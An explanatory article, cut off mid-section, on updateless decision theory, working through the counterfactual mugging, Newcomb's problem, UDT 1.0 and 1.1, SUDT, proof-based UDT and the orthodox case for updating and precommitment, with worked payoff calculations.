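# Updateless decision theory: choosing policies rather than acts

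## Policies, priors and the counterfactual mugging

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows it picks the plan that had the best prospects by the probabilities it held before its evidence came in, and carries out its part of that plan whatever it has learned since. On the more usual view, an agent revises its probabilities as it makes observations and takes the act that now looks best. The two procedures usually lead to the same act, but they can lead to different ones when somebody else's behaviour depends on what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. The standard test case is the counterfactual mugging, in which a stranger skilled at prediction asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return.

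### Acts, observations and policies

Suppose a walker has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Her *acts* are taking it and leaving it. Before choosing, she makes an *observation* of whether her barometer reads low or high. Her *prior* is the set of probabilities she assigns before she looks at the barometer. At that point she thinks rain is 40% likely, and she knows that the barometer reads low on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. *Utility* measures how much she likes an outcome. She assigns 10 to staying dry without the umbrella, 0 to getting soaked, and 6 to carrying the umbrella in any weather.

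```
rain 0.4 --+-- low  0.9   (branch 0.36)   take 6, leave 0
           +-- high 0.1   (branch 0.04)   take 6, leave 0

dry  0.6 --+-- low  0.2   (branch 0.12)   take 6, leave 10
           +-- high 0.8   (branch 0.48)   take 6, leave 10
```

Suppose the barometer reads low. To *update*, she strikes out the two "high" branches and rescales the probabilities of the others so that they sum to one. The results are her *posterior*, the probabilities she holds after seeing the evidence. Her posterior probability of rain is 0.36 / 0.48, or 75%. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 6 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so she takes it. After a high reading, the chance of rain falls to about 8% and the expected utility of leaving the umbrella is about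 9.2, so she leaves it.

She could also have chosen a *policy* before looking, which is a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. With two readings and two acts, she has four policies. Judged *ex ante*, or before the evidence arrives, "always take" and "always leave" are each worth 6, "take on low, leave on high" is worth 7.68, and the reverse is worth 4.32. The best policy prescribes the same acts she reaches by updating.

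The two methods agree in the umbrella case because the ex ante value of a policy is a sum with one part for each observation, and each part depends only on the act she assigns to that observation. She can therefore maximise each part separately, which amounts to updating on that observation and choosing the best act. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, accept that conditioning on what one observes is usually the best policy. They add that an agent that chooses policies can always copy an agent that updates, by choosing the policy of doing what updating would recommend, but an updating agent cannot always copy a policy-chooser. So by the standard of the prior, choosing policies never does worse. Most of the dispute is about whether the prior is the right standard once the evidence is in.

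### Predictors and Newcomb's problem

When the tree includes a predictor, the parts of the sum are no longer separate. A *predictor* is a being or program that forecasts what an agent would do and acts on the forecast. The best-known one appears in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

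The puzzle divides the two main theories of rational choice. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent prefers the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Under *causal decision theory*, it prefers the act that would do most to bring a good outcome about. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes the same distinction between how strongly an act correlates with good outcomes and what effect it has on them. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts the evidential value of taking one box at 950,000 and of taking both at 51,000 when the predictor is right 95% of the time. A causal theorist still takes both, because the money is already in the box or it isn't, and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

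Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that evidential decision theory recommends taking one box once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, far below 95%. But Neal sides with the causal theorists for any predictor that could be built today, which would work from statistical patterns in how people choose.

### The counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov set out the case that matters for updatelessness in a LessWrong post, *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor called Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, that the coin came up tails, and that it is therefore asking you for $100. Nothing else depends on whether you pay. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Omega can predict what you would have done after tails even when the coin lands heads. You know that Omega is honest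 and that the coin was fair, but you had not heard of the game until now.

Judged from before the toss, with dollars standing in for utility, an agent whose policy is to pay can expect

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and an agent whose policy is to refuse can expect nothing, since it neither pays after tails nor receives anything after heads. Judged from after the toss, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. The probability that the coin came up heads is now zero, and the $10,000 has dropped out of the sum along with it.

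In the umbrella example, the walker's act on a low reading did not affect how well she did on a high one. In the mugging, the payoff after heads depends on the act assigned to tails, so the ex ante sum no longer splits into parts that the agent can maximise separately. AlephNeil's later LessWrong post, *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, describes this change using decision trees. An ordinary tree has points where the player moves and points where nature moves, and a player who forgets nothing can solve it by working backwards from the end. The mugging adds a third kind of point, where the branch depends on what the player's strategy prescribes elsewhere in the tree, whether or not the player ever gets there.

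In the standard version, both evidential and causal theorists refuse to pay, even though evidential theorists take one box in Newcomb's problem. There, the agent doesn't know what is in the opaque box, so its act can be evidence about the contents. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying is evidence only that it would have been rich if the coin had landed heads. Both theories, in their usual form, begin by conditioning on what the agent has observed. That step is enough to make them reject paying, whether they then evaluate acts by causal effects or by correlations.

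Comparing policies instead of acts is not enough either. An agent that evaluates the policies "pay after tails" and "refuse after tails" using its *posterior* will again get −$100 and $0. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) therefore separates two requirements for acting as one would ideally have committed to act: the agent must choose a decision rule, and it must evaluate that rule without conditioning on its observations. The second requirement is the controversial one. The LessWrong post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) acknowledges that choosing the updateless action over the updating one means, to a first approximation, doing something bad by one's current lights.

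The counterfactual mugging can seem like a trick because it involves a mind-reading stranger. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game with the same structure that requires only an opponent who understands the player well. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance and may show it to Bob, who knows how she thinks. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws Low and updates on it, she shows the card, because Bob's probability then drops to zero and she loses nothing. But if she always shows a Low card, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High, and she loses a full dollar whenever she draws High. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she hides both cards, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. When she draws Low, hiding the card therefore costs her 25 cents, but the same policy would have saved her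 75 cents if she had drawn High.

### How accurate the predictor must be

Nesov's predictor never errs, but the ex ante case for paying survives a great deal of error. Let the predictor be right with probability *r*, whichever policy the agent has. After heads, an agent that would pay gets the $10,000 with probability *r*. An agent that would refuse gets it with probability 1 − *r*, when the predictor mistakes it for a payer. The two policies are then worth

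paying: 0.5 × *r* × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $5,000*r* − $50

refusing: 0.5 × (1 − *r*) × $10,000 = $5,000 − $5,000*r*

and paying comes out ahead when *r* is greater than 0.505. At 90% accuracy the figures are $4,450 and $500. At 50%, where the predictor might as well guess, they are $2,450 and $2,500, and the payer is simply out of pocket by half of $100. (It would be a mistake to ask only when paying is worth more than zero. That happens at any accuracy above 1%, but a refuser facing so poor a predictor would collect the prize almost every time the coin landed heads.) For a prize *B* and a price *c* the threshold is ½ + *c*/2*B*, and putting in Newcomb's million and thousand gives back Neal's 50.05%.

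The predictor's error rates may differ for payers and refusers. If it recognises a payer with probability *a* and mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *b*, paying is the better policy when *a* − *b* exceeds *c*/*B*, here one percentage point. Neal discusses a story in which a game-show oracle is right 99% of the time but asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Such an oracle can have an excellent record across contestants even if her forecast for this one would be the same whatever the contestant decided. In the mugging, *a* and *b* would then be equal for that agent, and paying would only lose money. Overall accuracy therefore matters less than whether the forecast would have differed had the agent's policy differed. Soares and Fallenstein think such forecasts are realistic in at least one setting, where programmers who know a system's inner workings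 predict its behaviour with, say, 90% accuracy.

### Why the case is so bare

Nesov specifies that the deal is unique, that you will never meet the predictor again, and that the predictor is entirely honest. Each condition rules out a reason for paying or refusing that an updating agent could accept, and that would therefore make the case useless as a test.

If the offer were repeated every week and the predictor judged people by their past conduct, paying $100 today would secure a place in next week's game, worth $4,950, so any updating agent would pay. Reputation has much the same effect. One reader answered Nesov's post with a story about a neighbour, Bob, who finds a lottery van outside your house while you are out. Two $100 tickets remain, one of which wins $10,000. Bob buys one for you, picks the loser, and asks for his $100 back. Most people feel that they owe it to him, but another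 reader pointed out that this feeling proves little, because you have to go on living next to Bob and would like him to do the same again.

Doubts about the predictor's honesty can favour either refusing or paying. A swindler could tell the same story, always report tails and never pay anyone. An agent that gives this possibility enough weight should refuse, and an updateless agent would refuse too if its prior made swindlers common enough. Alternatively, an agent might suspect that it is the predictor's simulation, run to find out what the real agent would do. Paying could then cause the real agent to receive $10,000, so even a causal theorist might pay. *Disentangling four motivations* notes that this reasoning drops the assumption that the predictor is telling the truth, since the predictor has told the agent that the coin landed tails. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same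 way in nearly all the branches of a many-worlds physics, which stops the agent from reasoning that a real counterpart in another branch is collecting the prize.

Some doubts remain even with these stipulations. Under the same post, a reader invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first predictor. If an agent expects to meet No-mega with probability *p* and the original predictor otherwise, paying is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so refusing is better once *p* is above about a third. The usual answer is that the problem specifies the original predictor and gives no reason to expect its opposite. That is a fair reply for this puzzle, but it implies that the best policy depends on the prior, which somebody has to specify.

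The mugging makes that awkward because nobody in it holds the prior that the calculation requires. The walker held hers while she stood in the hall, before she looked at the barometer, but the agent in the mugging learns the rules of the game and the result of the toss together. "Ex ante" here therefore refers to a constructed state of knowledge that includes the rules but not the result. One of Nesov's readers asked why anyone should evaluate the choice from that state when the agent's actual state of knowledge seems more natural. Another replied that if you want to be the sort of person who does something in a given situation, you had better do it when that situation arises.

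Nearly everyone agrees that an agent that can bind itself before the toss should do so. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which you forfeit $1,000 if you don't pay the $100. The disagreement is about whether an agent that had no chance to bind itself should pay.

Defenders of UDT hold that the agent should pay anyway, because paying belongs to the best policy. A more conservative answer is that a rational agent updates, and gets the benefits of commitment by binding itself in advance wherever it can. If it didn't bind itself, it keeps its $100. Other philosophers ask whether an act that flows from a rational disposition is thereby rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes how causal theorists can deny that it is, by praising the disposition to take one box while still condemning the act. On another reading, the prior partly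 reflects what the agent cares about. An agent that pays after tails still cares how things go after heads, and its prior records how much. Some theorists look for a middle course, on which an agent ignores some of what it has learned when it chooses but uses the rest.

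## Updateless decision theory and its versions

Defenders of UDT think that an agent in the counterfactual mugging has more at stake than the $100. The agent's way of deciding is fixed, like a program, and other people can copy, inspect or predict it. Its answer to the request for money therefore has effects wherever somebody has worked that answer out. This includes the case where the coin lands heads, because the predictor works out the answer before deciding whether to hand over the prize. On this view, an agent that rules out the heads case before choosing ignores most of its answer's effects.

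Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, put the rule informally: do what you would have chosen to bind yourself to do, if you had thought about this situation in advance. An agent that follows the rule should have no need to bind itself, whereas an updating agent often does. For example, an updating agent might want to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. But once the attack has happened, retaliating would leave it worse off, so it sees no reason to follow through, and the threat won't deter an opponent who knows this.

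Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case in which the updateless agent does not have to sacrifice anything. A researcher who can predict a wealthy trading program has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the program will stop it. The researcher will release it only if quite sure that the program would pay. An updating program that finds the virus released compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million and pays, so the researcher releases it. If the program's policy is to refuse, the researcher predicts this and does not release the virus. The prediction needn't be perfect. If the researcher always blackmails payers, refusing is the better policy as long as he mistakes a refuser for a payer less than two-thirds of the time.

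Wei Dai set out the theory in a LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), partly because he thought the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was unlikely to publish a rival, timeless decision theory, soon. Dai credited Nesov with the updateless answer to the mugging and claimed only to have understood it and stated it more clearly. Nesov had been arguing for that approach for months and had devised the mugging to show where it applied. Among philosophers who came close to the idea, Soares and Fallenstein name David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for deciding by overall policies, and Christopher Meacham, who proposed a similar procedure in 2010.

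### The agent and the world as programs

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The agent is a program S. Its input X is a string containing all its memories and sense data, and its output Y is its decision. The world is also a program, which may call S at various points as it runs. If S returns Y for input X, every program that calls S with X receives Y.

A world program might also contain a second program that always gives the same output as S, such as a predictor's model of the agent. S's choice of Y then has consequences through that program too. Dai calls these *logical consequences* because they follow from what the programs are and need no signal to pass between them.

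The agent doesn't know which program the world is, so its designer gives it a list of programs that it cares about. An *execution history* is the complete record of what happens when one of them runs. In the general form, the agent's utility function rates a whole list of histories, one for each program. If the agent cares about what happens in each program independently of the others, this reduces to the more familiar form of a prior over programs and a utility for each program's history.

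To decide, S takes each possible output Y in turn, supposes that it answers X with Y, and assigns probabilities to the histories that might result. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the quantity to maximise as

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where E runs over the possible lists of histories, U(E) is the utility of a list, and M(X, Y, E) is its probability on the supposition that the agent answers X with Y. Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition", since what a program will do is a mathematical question that the agent may be unable to settle. He assumes that the agent has such a faculty and does not say how to build one. He also leaves open how a designer could translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

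The mugging makes a short world program. Here it is with the sides of the coin swapped from Dai's original, to match the version in use so far:

```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "tails" and S("tails") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "heads" and predict(S, "tails") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

If S answers "tails" with "pay", the tails run ends with $0 and the heads run with $10,100, for an average of $5,050. If S refuses, both runs end with $100, so paying is better by $4,950 on average. When S receives the input "tails", it knows which of its answers to consider, but no step in the procedure deletes the heads run.

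An agent like this can still learn from experience, in the sense that its acts can vary with what it sees. Dai's second example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The world programs differ only in the order of the balls, and every order has the same weight. Suppose the first ball is red. Only the orders that begin with red call S with that input, so the others add the same amount to the total whatever S answers. The second ball is also red in four ninths of the orders that begin with red, and under a logarithmic score, stating the actual frequency gives the highest average score. S therefore answers 4/9, the same probability it would have reached by updating.

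### UDT 1.0 and the two buttons

Dai's first version now goes by the name UDT 1.0. Demski and colleagues write it in terms of observations and policies. For each observation *o*, the agent's policy π prescribes

π(*o*) = the act *a* with the highest E[*u* | π(*o*) = *a*],

where *u* is utility and E is an expectation under the prior. The condition after the bar means "my policy answers *o* with *a*". It does not include the information that *o* has happened. An evidential theorist would calculate E[*u* | *o*, and I do *a*] instead, which for paying in the mugging is −$100, where the updateless formula gives $4,950. (The definition is circular, since the agent reasons about the same policy that the formula defines. Programmers can handle this with *quining*, a technique that lets a program contain a description of itself.)

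UDT 1.0 varies one answer at a time and uses the prior to predict what the rest of the policy will do. Demski and colleagues show how this can go wrong. You offer the agent a red button and a green one, and explain that it will get $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. After its first press, you erase its memory of the press but not of the payoffs, tell it that this is its second try, and ask it to choose again.

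Pressing green twice is obviously best. But suppose that the prior gives probability *g* to the agent's pressing green on the other try, whichever button it presses on this one. The expected payoffs are then

green: $10*g*

red: $5(1 − *g*)

and red is better when 10*g* < 5 − 5*g*, or *g* < 1/3. If *g* is 0.2, for example, red is worth $4 and green only $2. An agent that holds the same low estimate on both tries presses red twice and collects $5. Its pessimism about itself turns out to be correct, and neither press looks like a mistake given the other, since changing just one of them would reduce the payoff to nothing.

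The agent would press green if it had a different prior, on which its two presses were almost certain to match, because green would then be worth nearly $10 and red nearly $5. It would also press green if you never told it which try it was on, because both tries would then present the same observation and one entry in the policy would govern both presses. Telling the agent "this is your second try" doesn't change the payoffs, but it splits one choice into two that UDT 1.0 has to coordinate.

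The case Dai used to expose the fault in 2010 shows that an agent can't fix it just by expecting its choices to match. Omega copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B. Each copy gets $10 if the two choices differ, and nothing if they match. If copy 1 thinks that copy 2 will choose as it does, both options look worthless. If it thinks that copy 2 will do the opposite, both options look equally good, so it might as well choose A, and copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A. The copies don't get the money under either of these symmetrical assumptions.

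A UDT 1.0 agent can still succeed if its designer gives it a mathematical intuition, M, that predicts copy 1 will choose A and copy 2 will choose B whatever happens. Each copy then makes its predicted choice. But the designer has to solve the problem first and write the solution into M, so the agent's success is little evidence that the decision rule works.

### UDT 1.1 and its cost

Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, sets the observation aside at first and compares complete policies. In the notation of Demski and colleagues, the agent's policy is

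π* = the policy π with the highest E[*u* | π* = π],

and only after finding it does the agent look up what it prescribes for the present observation. In McAllister's version, the mathematical intuition no longer takes an input and an output. It takes a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and the agent can do the whole calculation before it receives any input at all.

With two buttons and two tries there are four policies. Green twice is worth $10, red twice is worth $5, and the two policies that mix colors are worth nothing. The agent picks green twice and presses green on each try. It doesn't need the estimate *g*, because each policy already specifies what happens on the other try. In the copying case, the policy "1 chooses A, 2 chooses B" ties with its reverse. Both copies run the same program and break the tie in the same way, so each carries out its half of the same policy.

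The drawback of choosing a policy is the number of policies to compare. With two acts available at each of *n* observations, there are 2ⁿ policies, which is 1,024 for ten observations and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Memory makes this much worse, because an agent that remembers its past has a different observation for every possible history. Suppose the walker with the barometer decides about her umbrella on ten successive days and may take account of all her readings so far. She has 2,046 possible histories, so the number of policies has 616 digits, whereas UDT 1.0 would have her compare two acts each morning.

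Demski and colleagues conclude that nobody could build a powerful agent that settles every response in one big computation, because a realistic agent has to do some new thinking when a situation arises. They therefore find UDT 1.0 the more promising starting point, although their theorems about when such an agent would leave itself unmodified require that it face no coordination failures of the two-button kind. For many problems the choice of version doesn't matter. The mugging involves only one decision, and in the urn each answer contributes separately to the score, so choosing the answers one by one still leads to the best policy.

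### Choosing policies and not updating

Soares and Fallenstein use the term *policy selection* for comparing whole policies. The agent lists every mapping from observations to acts, evaluates each one, and applies the best to what it has observed. They point out that even a causal theorist could do this by evaluating policies causally. Such an agent refuses to pay the blackmailer. It behaves as though it couldn't tell whether it was really looking at a released virus or was only a step in the researcher's prediction.

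The recipe makes two changes, and neither is enough alone. An agent that evaluates policies but still conditions on tails refuses to pay, as the mugging showed. The diagrams in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* show why the opposite combination also fails. They have separate nodes for the agent's act and the rule that produces it, and an accurate prediction depends on the rule. Suppose a causal theorist stops conditioning on the coin but still evaluates acts. Setting the act to "pay" doesn't change the rule, so it doesn't change the prediction. Paying then costs $100 half the time and gains nothing, so its expected value is −$50.

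The same paper uses a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that updates on seeing the million has no reason to leave the $1,000 in the first box, so it takes both. Because the predictor usually foresees this, the agent seldom sees the million. Its expected winnings are $11,000, compared with $990,010 for an agent that would take only the full box.

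This problem tests whether a theory updates, while a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs tests what kind of connection between choice and outcome it recognises. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Neither choice physically affects the other, so a causal theorist defects even when choosing policies. But the programs cannot give different outputs, and an agent that takes this into account cooperates. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the second idea in UDT, alongside policy selection, is that the agent should reason as if it were choosing the output of an algorithm, wherever that algorithm runs.

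Combining the two questions gives six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Causal, updating | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Functional, updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Evidential, updateless | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Causal, updateless | one box | one box | defect |
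| Functional, updateless | one box | one box | cooperate |

### Functional decision theory

The "functional" rows refer to *functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed after UDT. An agent following it chooses as it would want all instances of its decision function to choose. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* analyses the theory as updatelessness plus a logical notion of causation, in which changing an algorithm's output changes everything that depends on that output. The theory as Yudkowsky and Soares present it is therefore the last row of the table, and the updating version is a new combination.

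That makes it a very close relative of UDT. Like UDT 1.0, its published form selects the output for the present observation rather than the whole mapping. It is less clear whether "if my policy were π" means the same thing in both theories. Demski and colleagues write UDT with ordinary conditional expectations and describe its spirit as evidential. The mechanised-graph paper allows that Dai intended an evidential theory but classes UDT with functional decision theory. It adds that neither theory has a formal definition, which makes it hard to say where they would differ.

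The updateless evidential theory gives the same answers as functional decision theory on all three problems in the table and needs only observed correlations. The mechanised-graph paper suggests that this simpler theory is probably an adequate substitute, because the two seem to disagree only on problems that some philosophers consider badly defined. However, three test problems are a small sample.

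### A toy version: SUDT

Benja Fallenstein's *SUDT* (2014), short for Simple Updateless Decision Theory, reduces the theory to what is needed to work through puzzles. A problem consists of a set of possible worlds with a prior over them, a set of situations in which the agent might act, the acts available in each situation, and a function that gives the outcome of every policy in every world. SUDT recommends the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior. Fallenstein says that SUDT does not replace UDT.

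The example in *SUDT* is a harsher version of counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads, tells you that it landed heads, and asks you to say H or T. If you say H, humanity has a splendid future, and if you say T, Omega destroys the world. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have predicted what you would say after heads and done the reverse, destroying the world for H and giving humanity a splendid future for T. A policy of saying H therefore saves the world with probability 1/1,000, compared with 999/1,000 for a policy of saying T. SUDT recommends T, even to an agent that knows its own world will end as a result. This may be harder to accept than giving up $100 in the original problem.

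Fallenstein defends the answer by arguing that the agent is a computation, and that the same computation determines what Omega does after tails, even if nobody ever experiences being asked. The agent's reasoning therefore doesn't belong only to the world it finds itself in. A reader objected that someone who cares only about the world he inhabits would still say H. Fallenstein agreed, but replied that a decision theory takes an agent's values as given. An agent with ordinary unselfish values would still have to choose between updating and not updating, and SUDT tells it which to choose.

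In a second case, from the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh, the evidence makes the other worlds improbable without ruling them out. Omega puts a million people with the same values in separate rooms and tosses the same biased coin. After heads, it asks everyone to say H or T, and all must say H for the world to survive. After tails, it asks one person chosen at random, who must say T. Each person is a million times more likely to be asked after heads, so anyone who updates on being asked will put the odds at about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads. If they all reason this way and say H, the world survives only when the coin lands heads, one time in 1,000, whereas it survives 999 times in 1,000 if they all follow the policy of saying T.

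### A version that searches for proofs

*Proof-based* UDT tries to derive the function from policies to outcomes that SUDT assumes. Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that receives the source code of the agent and of its environment, along with a list of possible outcomes ranked from best to worst. For each outcome, starting with the best, it goes through the policies one at a time and checks whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the outcome follows if the agent adopts that policy. It returns the first policy for which there is such a proof.

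They run the algorithm on a variant of the blackmail case, where the outcomes in millions of dollars are 0, −100 and −150. It starts with the best outcome, 0, and returns "refuse" because there is a proof that refusing leads to 0, since the blackmailer's model of the agent would also refuse. Paying has no such proof because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. The algorithm doesn't need separate information about where the agent's copies are in the environment, because any valid proof must already have traced them.

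No computer could complete this search, because it has to determine whether a proof of any length exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best policy, not a practical method. A more serious problem is that the algorithm helps only where outcomes are provable, which excludes most situations involving chance. It can also do badly against a weaker opponent. In a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives the number they wrote in dollars if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. A human who knows that the algorithm will predict her choice writes 9, and the algorithm predicts this and writes 1.

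The algorithm can also go wrong because, in logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose we ask it which of High, Medium and Low would be the best output for a program that always outputs Low. Peano arithmetic can prove that the program does not output Medium, so it can also prove that if the program outputs Medium, the best possible outcome follows. The algorithm may recommend Medium solely because of that proof.

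This problem arises less easily when the algorithm evaluates itself. If Peano arithmetic could prove that the algorithm does not return some policy, the algorithm would find a vacuous proof that this policy leads to the best outcome and return it, contradicting the first proof. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove that the algorithm does not return a given policy, and the algorithm picks the policy with the best provable outcome. Soares and Fallenstein do not think this solves the problem, because the definition still gives wrong answers about simpler programs.

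### How a policy bears on outcomes

Every version so far needs an account of what would happen if the agent adopted a policy π that it will not adopt. Dai leaves this to mathematical intuition, and SUDT includes it in the problem statement. The formulas in *Understanding Trust* use a conditional expectation, which is undefined when the agent is certain that it won't adopt π. Adding a little uncertainty about its choice makes the expectation defined, but not necessarily sensible. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the best act only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. Conditional on taking that act, the agent would expect to be broken, so it might reject the act.

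Diagrams have a similar gap, because drawing one for the Prisoner's Dilemma requires somebody to recognise that the two players run the same algorithm. This may be hard if the second is written in another programming language. The connection may also be partial. An opponent might copy the agent's choice 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise, or might act on a rough model of the agent that doesn't include its program. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general method for working out how much such an opponent's behaviour would change with the agent's policy. Later versions build on *logical induction*, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, but they too need an account of what follows from supposing a different policy.

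The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises the same difficulty for functional decision theory. Its calculations require the probabilities of various outcomes if the theory recommended a different act. But logic determines what the theory recommends, so supposing that it recommended a different act means supposing something impossible.

The difficulty is barely noticeable in the mugging because Nesov stipulates that the predictor's forecast matches the agent's policy, so anyone can work out the payoffs. An agent outside the puzzle has to discover such connections for itself. It could discover physical causes by experiment. The mechanised-graph paper, for example, describes randomly assigning decision rules to similar agents and recording how each group fares. But nobody has described an experiment that would make an algorithm give a different output everywhere at once.

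## The case for updating and binding oneself in advance

In the counterfactual mugging, an updating agent knows that the coin landed tails, so paying leaves it $100 poorer than refusing, whatever the predictor did or would have done. It can reach this conclusion without working out what would follow if its algorithm gave a different output everywhere at once. An orthodox decision theorist can agree that paying belongs to the better policy, but the agent could have chosen between policies only before the toss. Now it has to choose between two acts, one of which costs $100 and achieves nothing. On this view, the agent should have secured the benefits of the better policy before the toss, by buying a binding commitment if one was available.

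### What a binding commitment is worth

Suppose the agent hears about the game before the toss and expects to refuse to pay unless it binds itself in advance. Binding itself to pay raises its expected winnings from zero to $4,950, so it should accept any price for the commitment up to that amount. At exactly $4,950, it would gain $5,050 overall after heads and lose $5,050 after tails.

Nesov's contract, under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses to pay the $100, works without changing how the agent decides. If the coin lands tails, the agent pays because losing $100 is better than losing $1,000. Any forfeit above $100 would work. The seller never expects to collect the forfeit, so the contract could be cheap. Even if the predictor is right only 90% of the time, the commitment is worth $3,950 in expectation.

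A causal theorist has to sign a binding contract early enough to affect the prediction. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer 2024) gives the example of a predictor that works from the agent's DNA at birth, so nothing the agent signs as an adult can affect the forecast. In the mugging, such a contract would cost a causal theorist $50 on average and do nothing to win the prize. An evidential theorist would still want it until she learned how the coin had landed, because signing would be evidence of a favourable forecast.

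Once an agent knows that the coin landed tails, committing to pay can only lose her money. An agent who learns the rules and the result together therefore never gets the chance to follow the orthodox advice, which is to commit before the toss. The orthodox theorist can call this bad luck, and compare her to a homeowner who wishes she had insured her house before it burned down but gains nothing by sending the insurer a premium afterwards.

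### Announcing a policy and abandoning it

Economists have long treated the gap between the best plan and the best act in this way. The classic statement is *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), in which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott named the problem *time inconsistency*. A policy that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best when the government has to carry it out.

Suppose unions and employers set wages for the coming year based on the inflation they expect, and the central bank then chooses inflation of 2% or 6%. The higher rate does 4 points of damage. If prices rise faster than the wage-setters expected, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people, a gain of 6 points. If prices rise more slowly than expected, firms lay people off, a loss of 6 points.

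| | Bank chooses 2% | Bank chooses 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Wage-setters expected 2% | 0 | 2 |
| Wage-setters expected 6% | −6 | −4 |

The bank announces 2% inflation. Abandoning that policy raises the score from 0 to 2 if the wage-setters believe the announcement, and from −6 to −4 if they don't. The wage-setters can work this out too, so they expect 6%, and the country ends up at −4 when it could have had 0. The bank is in much the same position as a causal theorist facing Newcomb's two boxes, because the wages are already fixed and one choice is better by the same amount either way.

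Kydland and Prescott wanted to take away the bank's discretion through simple rules that would be slow and difficult to change, rather than advise it to keep a promise that had stopped being useful. They suggested, for example, that new rules take effect only two years after the legislature passed them. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed another remedy, appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker in the example puts the damage from 6% inflation at 7 points instead of 4, she prefers 2% whatever the wage-setters expect, so she keeps the promise by doing what looks best to her at the time.

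Game theory has a similar requirement. A *game tree* sets out the possible moves in order, and a plan is *sequentially rational* if each act it prescribes is best when the player takes it, given what the player then believes and what will happen afterwards. Working backwards through the wage game shows that the bank will choose 6% whatever the wage-setters expect. Planning to choose 2% is better ex ante, provided the wage-setters know about the plan, but it is not sequentially rational, so they have no reason to believe the bank will follow it.

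No such conflict arises for a single person who faces only chance and forgets nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, cite the standard result that in these problems a plan is optimal if and only if the person never has reason to depart from it along the way. The walker with the barometer is an example. An orthodox theorist can therefore attribute the conflict, when it does arise, to a special feature of the situation, such as other people's expectations or a change in the agent's tastes, and look for a remedy there.

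### Control over later acts

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2021) argues that an agent can't just adopt the best plan and stick to it, because the agent directly controls only its present act and should treat its future acts like someone else's. He defends this view against a puzzle from the philosopher Arif Ahmed.

An opaque box contains $100 if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. A transparent box beside it is empty. You take one box or both. Before you learn what you have won, you must bet on whether the predictor was right about you. Betting on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, while betting on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

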